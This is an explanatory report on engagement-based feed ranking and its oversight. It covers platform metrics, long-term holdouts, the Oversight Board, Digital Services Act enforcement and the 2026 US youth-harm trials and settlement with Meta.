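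The researchers compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others. In the boosted group, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Recommendations shifted towards games, anime and celebrity videos, and the shift continued after the boost ended. The model had no data on the campaign's purpose, which was to get people to stop watching. Luo and colleagues think it had been showing some users less celebrity material than they wanted, and that their responses to the reminders gave it new evidence of their tastes, which led it to recommend more entertainment.

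The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign backfired, but the reason is less certain. Only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. The estimated effect on people who saw one because of the boost is therefore a 93% rise in late-night use, which is surprisingly large for a video of under 30 seconds. The reminders may also have worked as advertisements for celebrity entertainment, and users did play a larger share of the app's recommendations in almost every category.

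A platform could keep reactions to such campaigns out of the model's training data, although the study did not test this. It could also keep measuring late-night use after a campaign ends. If staff had counted only how many people watched the reminders, they would have thought the campaign worked.

### Surveys and quality ratings inside the platforms

Many platforms already use some signals other than engagement. Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven platforms. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, is the former Facebook data scientist who criticised the company's handling of quality measures.

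Five of the seven platforms used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" But the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls the use of surveys in recommendations "far from pervasive". The seven platforms had sent staff to a workshop on the subject, so they may well use surveys more than others do.

Few users answer these surveys, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still be useful across a large number of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

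Answers also depend on the wording, so people respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?". They also rarely give a rating below four out of five, so YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three favourable options in between. Staff can also choose a question because it gives the answer they want. Former Facebook employees said the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to find misinformation, but it makes the survey a poor independent test of what users value.

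A *quality rating* scores a post or its source regardless of who views it. For example, Google pays people to rate search results, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. These ratings don't require users to answer questions, but someone at the company has to define quality. Cunningham and colleagues report that higher-quality posts often get less engagement, particularly in politics and health. A team judged by short-term engagement therefore has a reason to give quality less weight.

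### Why short tests can favour the wrong change

Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before a launch review. A *long-term holdout* withholds one or more changes from a random group of users for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues describe three cases in which the early result was misleading.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks in 2012 | Clicks fell | More users kept returning |
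| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | After three months it had recovered and risen above the holdout's |
| Facebook removed many quality ratings from some users' ranking | Activity rose in the first month, with views up about 0.4% | After two years, activity was lower |

In the Facebook case, the two-year result favoured keeping the quality ratings, although a one-month test would have favoured removing them. This is probably because clickbait gets an immediate click but gradually puts people off the site.

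For example, suppose a change makes each user 1% more active straight away but drives away an extra 0.2% of users every month. After two weeks, total activity is up about 0.9%, so the change passes its launch review. The gain is gone after five months, and after a year activity is down 1.4%.

Early results can correctly show the direction of an effect but misstate its size. When Facebook tested a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. The three-month trial in 2020 found a drop of 20%, although the two tests may have used different feeds.

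The published examples are a selected sample. YouTube's results come from one of its own executives, and platforms have little reason to publicise a long test that favoured clickbait. The examples show that results can reverse in longer tests, but not how often this happens. Long holdouts, like short A/B tests, also miss much of the harm from changes in what publishers write.

### Holding ranking teams to long-term results

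Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. After three weeks, a team with such a target would have had good reason to reject YouTube's demotion of trashy videos. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by 16 specialists for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes changing what companies measure and publish. It argues that ranking should serve *long-term user value*, meaning what people would choose on reflection rather than on impulse.

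The first proposal is that platforms publish the measures they use to judge ranking teams. Platforms track hundreds or thousands of measures, but the few that determine whether a team has succeeded show what the company most wants from its feed. Outsiders have reason to worry if those few all concern engagement.

A platform could publish one set of measures and privately use another, so Moehring and colleagues recommend audits. They would let platforms keep some measures secret when disclosure would reveal an unreleased product. They also want platforms to disclose how heavily the ranking weighs each signal. Platforms could disguise a signal's influence by changing its units, since measuring viewing time in seconds instead of minutes makes its weight 60 times smaller without affecting the feed. The researchers therefore want platforms to adjust each weight for how much the signal normally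 varies.

The second proposal is a holdout of at least 12 months, with a new one starting every year. The platform would stop changing how the feed works for a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else on how many people still use the app, what they say about it and how much harm they experience. It would publish the results. Changes meant only to prevent immediate harm, such as suicide, would still reach the holdout group.

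An auditor would have to check the holdout group as well. If engineers stopped updating that group's models, its feed would get steadily worse, and the company's new ranking would look good by comparison. The report also recommends including extra people from the heaviest 1% of users, because an average can hide harm to a small group.

Under the third proposal, platforms would let users choose a feed designed for long-term value and would make it the default for minors. *Better Feeds* (2025), the institute's summary for policymakers worldwide, recommends making it the default for everyone. Defaults affect which settings people use. When Meta let users hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

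*Better Feeds* points out that a ranking team's pay may depend on its targets, but it does not propose a pay scheme. Besides publishing those targets, a company could withhold part of the team's bonus until the 12-month results arrive. This would give the team a reason to accept a short-term loss, like the one YouTube saw at first.

It is hard to tell which team deserves the credit. A platform may make hundreds of changes in a year, and a single holdout measures only their combined effect. If nine changes each raise satisfaction by 0.2% and a tenth lowers it by 1%, the total is still up by 0.8%, and every team gets a bonus. Separate holdouts for the largest changes would reveal the harmful one, though each needs enough users to detect a small effect. Staff may also have changed teams before the results come in.

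Choosing what to measure is harder still. Surveys reach few people, those who answer may differ from those who don't, and a model that predicts the missing answers can be wrong in ways that favour some groups. Because the platform chooses at random whom to ask, surveys are harder for an organised group to flood than likes or reports. But once ranking depends on predicted answers, creators can learn which kinds of post score well, and a team can search for a survey question that makes its product look good.

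Retention, the share of people who keep using the app, is easier to measure than satisfaction and harder to fake, but people also return to apps they regret using. A team paid for long-term retention could have earned a bonus for the sleep campaign, which kept people watching late at night for weeks. Moehring and colleagues therefore suggest checking platforms' figures against independent surveys, which can be run without access to company data. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their experiences online.

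## Checks from outside: the Oversight Board, European law and the courts

The Knight-Georgetown specialists want platforms to publish how they judge their ranking teams and to accept audits, but no company has to take their advice. Some outsiders do have power over platforms. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's enforcement decisions, regulators enforce the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), and American courts hear lawsuits over harm to young users.

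| | Oversight Board | DSA regulators | US courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | The case, plus Meta's answers to questions, which Meta sometimes refuses to give | Yearly risk assessments, audit reports and internal data they demand | Internal documents and sworn testimony that a lawsuit brings out |
| Whom they can bind | Meta, on the post or account in the case | For the strictest duties, platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU | The companies sued, in the places the case covers |
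| How fast they act | About 90 days after accepting an ordinary case | Two years from investigation to fine in the case of X | Two years and eight months from lawsuit to judgment in New Mexico |

### The Oversight Board's money, cases and powers

Meta funds the Board through a trust, so it does not pay the members directly. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It has added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Social Media Today points out that the renewal "wasn't a given". Meta can't dismiss a member over a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to renew the Board's funding. So far that possibility has not stopped the Board from criticising Meta in public.

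Users can appeal to the Oversight Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three kinds of ruling, all binding on Meta. A standard decision is a full review with recommendations. A summary decision covers a post on which Meta reversed its decision after the Board picked the case, and an expedited decision deals with urgent danger offline.

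In 2023 the Board received nearly 400,000 appeals and published just over 50 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. It overturned Meta's original decision in roughly nine cases out of ten. The Board looks for difficult cases that affect many users or raise questions about the rules, so this figure is not Meta's overall error rate.

The process can also start late. In February 2026 Meta disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders and whose name contained a racial slur. On 2 December, ten months later, the Oversight Board announced in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) that it would examine the ban. The user had not appealed, but Meta referred the case because it wanted advice on when a name or picture alone justifies a ban.

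An Oversight Board ruling on one post has little effect unless Meta applies it to other posts. Meta has promised to do so for identical posts in the same context where feasible. The Board can only recommend broader changes. Meta has to reply but may refuse, as it did with several of the Board's proposals on cross-check.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) classifies 74% of 317 recommendations to Meta as implemented, in progress, or, according to Meta, "work it already does". The last group required no change, and work in progress may never be finished. The share that Meta has carried out because of the Board must therefore be lower than 74%, though this figure alone does not show by how much. News reports often omit these distinctions and say that Meta has implemented about 75% of the recommendations. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, according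 to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

### What the Board has said about automated enforcement

In January 2025 Meta announced, without consulting the Board, that it would use software less to search for violations. The Board was worried that software would then do too little, and in April it asked Meta to study whether the change would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis.

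Two months later, the Oversight Board ruled on a faked video of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting an online game. It concluded that Meta was probably leaving up a lot of scam material because ordinary reviewers had no authority to enforce the rule against fake celebrity endorsements. Only specialist teams could enforce it, and few posts reach them. More accurate software would not have helped much if the reviewers who received its flags could not act on them.

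The Board's concerns in 2026 have included excessive enforcement. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that in June the Board raised "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts. After considering videos of sexual harassment on public transport in India and Brazil, the Board also asked Meta to widen its exceptions for posts that raise awareness of abuse and to explain them better to reviewers. A classifier or a hurried reviewer may recognise the harassment in such a video but miss that the person posting it is condemning it.

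The Board can speak more quickly by issuing a statement than by deciding a case, but Meta doesn't have to obey a statement. In October 2026 the Board's co-chairs issued one on elections and on Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account, which shares its name with an American protest movement (Oversight Board, 2026).

### Why the Board seldom reaches ranking

Appeals suit post removals better than ranking changes, because a user needs a decision to appeal against. Meta usually notifies the author when it removes a post, but nobody gets a notice when a new ranking weight moves the post from second place to ninth in a million feeds, and no single user can show that the change was wrong. A case about one post is also poor evidence on a ranking change, because the effects appear only in averages.

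The Board could examine ranking more broadly in a policy advisory opinion, but Meta decides when to ask for one. When the Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, it asked how News Feed had affected the visibility of his posts, and Meta declined to answer. The Board can still recommend ranking changes, but without the results of Meta's A/B tests it has little basis for choosing one.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

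The DSA deals more directly with how feeds are ranked. Since August 2023, the largest platforms have had to assess each year how their services could spread illegal material, harm users' rights, distort elections or damage the health of minors. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing the ranking.

They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on the risks. The Commission enforced this rule in April 2024, after TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as gift vouchers. TikTok had not assessed the risks of addiction before launch. It suspended the scheme within days of the Commission opening a case, and 105 days after the opening it was legally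 bound to keep the scheme out of the EU. This is the Act's best result so far in reviewing a feature launch. The Commission could act quickly partly because the missing assessment was easy to prove and the rewards were easy to switch off.

The Act requires the company to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations. Compliance staff check that the company identifies risks properly and takes measures against them. Their head reports directly to the management body, can warn it about risks, and cannot be removed without its approval. Samidh Chakrabarti had no such direct route at Facebook, where he reported to the executive who told him to stop complaining about the policy department.

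However, the compliance function cannot veto launches. At Meta, the company that provides Facebook and Instagram in the EU is an Irish subsidiary, so a compliance officer can have full access to the board in Dublin while executives in California choose the ranking targets. The Act gives the officer a right to be heard, but that right is less useful if the people hearing the officer cannot change the product.

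The Act also lets users complain about an enforcement decision free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's response, which cannot be decided by software alone. This does not clearly require a person to read every complaint, and a supervisor who approves a model's answers in bulk would add very little oversight. The rule still limits how far Meta can automate appeals in the EU.

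Users must also have the choice of a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. Facebook and Instagram offered one but switched people back to the recommended feed when they reopened the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought an urgent case against Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to let Dutch users keep their choice. Meta had two weeks to comply or face a penalty of €100,000 a day. It said it would appeal. The case produced an order on ranking much faster than the Commission usually does.

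Since October 2025, approved researchers have had the right to demand internal data to study these risks. This could let outsiders test company claims they have so far had to take on trust, such as claims about how a ranking change affects hostile posts.

### Reversals at the dispute bodies

A user who loses a complaint can take it to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fee if it loses. The body normally has 90 days to decide, but the platform does not have to follow the decision.

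According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They reversed the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. As with YouTube's appeals in 2020, that figure can't be applied to all removals.

Some reversals are also not evidence that the platform misjudged the post. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body set up with €15 million from the Oversight Board's trust, rules for the user if the platform fails to send it the disputed material. Suppose a body closes 100 cases. The user wins 40 by default, and the body reads the posts in the other 60 and reverses 20 decisions. The published reversal rate would be 60%, but the body would have found a mistake in only a third of the posts it read. A platform could lower its reversal rate just by sending the disputed material.

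Only a tiny share of enforcement decisions reach a dispute body. These bodies help the people who use them, and a pattern in their rulings could reveal a faulty rule. But the bodies cannot order a platform to correct its classifier.

### Auditors chosen by the platform

Every year, an outside firm must audit each of the largest platforms to check whether it is meeting its duties. The platform chooses and pays the firm, which gives the firm a reason not to be too harsh if it wants the work next year. The Act has some safeguards against this. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and must not audit it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

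The auditor gives a verdict on each duty and then an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative, whether the platform left a minor gap in its paperwork or ignored a serious danger to children. Readers therefore need the verdicts on individual duties to see how serious a failure was.

In the first round of audits, which platforms published in late 2024, some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. That may have been prudent for the firms, but it left the public without an independent verdict on some of the subjects where one would have been most useful.

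An audit can also pass a procedure that achieves little. An auditor might confirm that a company holds a risk meeting before each launch, keeps minutes and assigns someone to follow up, even if the company approves every launch. To find out whether oversight changes anything, the auditor would have to ask which launches the company stopped or altered, and what happened to users afterwards.

Platforms must publish the audit reports, but may remove confidential information first. Regulators receive the full version.

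### From the fine on X to infinite scroll

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It found that X misled users by selling blue "verified" ticks without properly checking who was behind the accounts, that X's public database of advertisements was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. The same day, TikTok avoided a fine over its own advertising database by making binding commitments to improve it. X challenged the decision against it in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

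The Commission continued to investigate X's ranking and its handling of illegal posts separately, and the fine did not cover either. In January 2026 the Commission widened the ranking investigation to include X's planned move to a recommender based on its chatbot Grok. Enforcement has produced results on transparency first because proving that a database lacks a search function is much easier than proving that a ranking model makes people more hostile.

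On 6 February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Commission's reasoning that infinite scroll keeps rewarding users with new videos and can put them into "autopilot mode". The Commission also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the tiny effect they had in TikTok's own test. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

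In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding on Facebook and Instagram. It wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). In November the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because it could lead children and vulnerable users into a "rabbit hole" of harmful videos (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). TikTok called those findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

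After a preliminary finding, the company can read the Commission's evidence, reply to it, and offer changes before any final decision. That decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual sales. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

The Commission's slow pace weakens that threat. It opened its addictive-design investigations into TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in May 2024, and each took about two years to reach even a preliminary finding. If TikTok changed its algorithm almost weekly, as its former engineer Ruofan Ding said, it went through about 100 versions in that time. The Commission can keep up only by setting outcomes that every version must achieve, such as a limit on night-time use by children, or by banning a feature that all the versions share. Infinite scroll is such a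 feature, which may be one reason the Commission chose it.

### The American trials of 2026

American courts deal with harm that has already happened. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, negligent in designing platforms that harmed a young woman. It awarded her $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google (Reuters, *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids*, 2026). These sums are trivial for the companies, but the trial was a test for thousands of similar cases. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

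A second case of this kind went to trial against Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, in late October (Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026)). YouTube and TikTok had already settled with the plaintiff, a Florida teenager. The terms of TikTok's settlement are confidential (Stan's *TikTok settles second addiction case* (2026)). Settlements like this compensate the plaintiff but let the company avoid a public trial.

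New Mexico sued Meta for misleading young users about the dangers of its apps. The jury had to estimate how many people under 18 would not have used the apps if they had been properly informed of the risks. It found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

A judge then heard a separate claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, and on 6 August he agreed. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a five-year fund to reduce the harm but refused the state's request to make it redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). He did order warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for users under 18. Those measures cover only New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal (PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered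 new child safeguards for Meta*).

### What the trials brought out

A trial can make a company's own measurements public. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, cites Instagram research from June 2019 on inappropriate contact with children, which reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In an internal chat in October 2020, an employee said that the feature People You May Know was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

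The system recommended accounts similar to those a user already followed, so even when it worked as intended, it showed more children's accounts to adults who followed them. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta safety engineer, testified that a product that is good at matching people with their interests will also do so for someone whose interest is little girls. A reviewer who checks posts one at a time would miss this problem, because a child's holiday photo breaks no rule. To find it, someone had to check who was receiving the recommendations.

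Other documents concern time spent on the apps. In August 2022 staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it when they would probably otherwise be asleep. A 2020 presentation contained a diagram with arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and from fewer sessions to less time spent. The diagram shows why a safety team proposing fewer notifications would have struggled in launch review.

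The 26% would mean more alongside the share of recommendations to ordinary adults that were teenagers. Behaviour associated with problematic use is not a diagnosis, and the chat message is one employee's statement. Most of the documents also predate the first DSA audits, so those auditors did not overlook them in the year they examined. Still, published audit reports mainly give verdicts on legal duties and would not normally include the share of a groomer's recommendations that were children. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose such figures, although usually years after staff first calculated them.

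### The settlement with the states

The largest American case ended before a verdict. State attorneys general claimed that Meta had hooked children on its apps and misled the public, and a federal trial began in Oakland, California, in August 2026. On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

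The judge approved the main settlement the same day, which gave Meta six months to make most of the product changes (PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026)). Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. They can also choose a feed that isn't personalised. These terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

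Meta also has to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful material within six hours. That would be a big improvement on its record with reports of scam messages, but the target measures only speed. A company could meet it by rejecting easy reports at once and leaving the hardest tenth for later, so someone would have to check a sample of the responses to see whether they were right.

The settlement provides for an auditor. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on the firm. The auditor can question staff, examine raw data and internal messages, and take concerns straight to the committee. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

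This arrangement fixes one weakness of the European audits, since the platform cannot choose the auditor alone. But the states will probably have to keep the reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit group of safety professionals, pointed out that parents will therefore be unable to judge the results for themselves. Béjar wants someone independent of Meta to measure the harm young people experience.

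The settlement does not cover infinite scroll, so American teenagers may keep a feature that the Commission wants Meta to switch off in Europe. About $5 billion of the money depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. Meta has a commercial reason to want this, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can otherwise go to TikTok. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, sees the deal partly as a move against those rivals. Spread over ten years, the full $17.1 billion is about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

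### Free speech, paperwork and what regulators can see

A feed is a selection of other people's speech, so a government that can order changes to it could also use that power against opinions it dislikes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that the Constitution's free-speech protection covers platforms when they choose and arrange posts under their own rules. It left open whether the protection also covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Ranking by predicted engagement is at least close to that kind of feed, so it may not be protected.

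Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers got around Section 230 by relabelling editorial decisions as product defects. It also says experts dispute the idea of social media addiction behind the verdicts. The Section 230 objection is strongest when a court blames a platform for recommending particular posts. A night-time block or a limit on notifications is much easier to defend because it applies whatever the posts say.

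The scientific objection has some merit too. The New Mexico judge relied partly on rising rates of depression, but acknowledged that genes, family, poverty and violence affect teenagers' mental health. The trial documents are better evidence of what Meta knew about its users' behaviour than of how much depression its apps caused.

American officials also object to the DSA on free-speech grounds. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the Act, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. The fine on X is weak support for that charge, because it was for misleading ticks and missing data, not for failing to remove posts. But the Act's wider duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" is vague. A cautious platform could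 meet it by hiding lawful political posts, and users would struggle to detect this.

The opposite complaint is that companies can meet the formal requirements without reducing the harm. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had filed four yearly risk assessments without much reducing the risk from scam advertisements. Fines change this only if they exceed what a company earns from the conduct, and Meta's staff expected scam ads to earn more than the fines would cost.

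Companies also have reason to concentrate on whatever the authorities check, as Meta did with its Ad Library. The new American rules give Meta reason to monitor how long teenagers use their accounts more closely than what the feed shows them during their two hours. Companies would find it harder to satisfy an outside check this way if the inspector drew a random sample of users and posts without telling them in advance. The DSA lets the Commission demand the data for such a sample, and the settlement's auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, so both could do this now.
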